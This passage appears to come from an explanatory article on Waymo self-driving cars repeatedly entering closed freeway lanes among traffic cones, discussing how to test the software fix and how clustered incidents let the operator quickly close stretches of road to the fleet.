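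Closed freeway lanes are difficult because their layouts vary. Waymo could replay the 13 incidents from April and May, but a better test would use types of closure its engineers had not studied while writing the fix. It would also include another hazard, such as a slow lorry beside the cones, because part of the original fault was that the software prioritised other hazards.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so the incidents in a cluster are not independent, and the first can serve as a warning. If one car drives in among traffic cones, the operator can close that stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet within minutes, long before anyone retrains a model.
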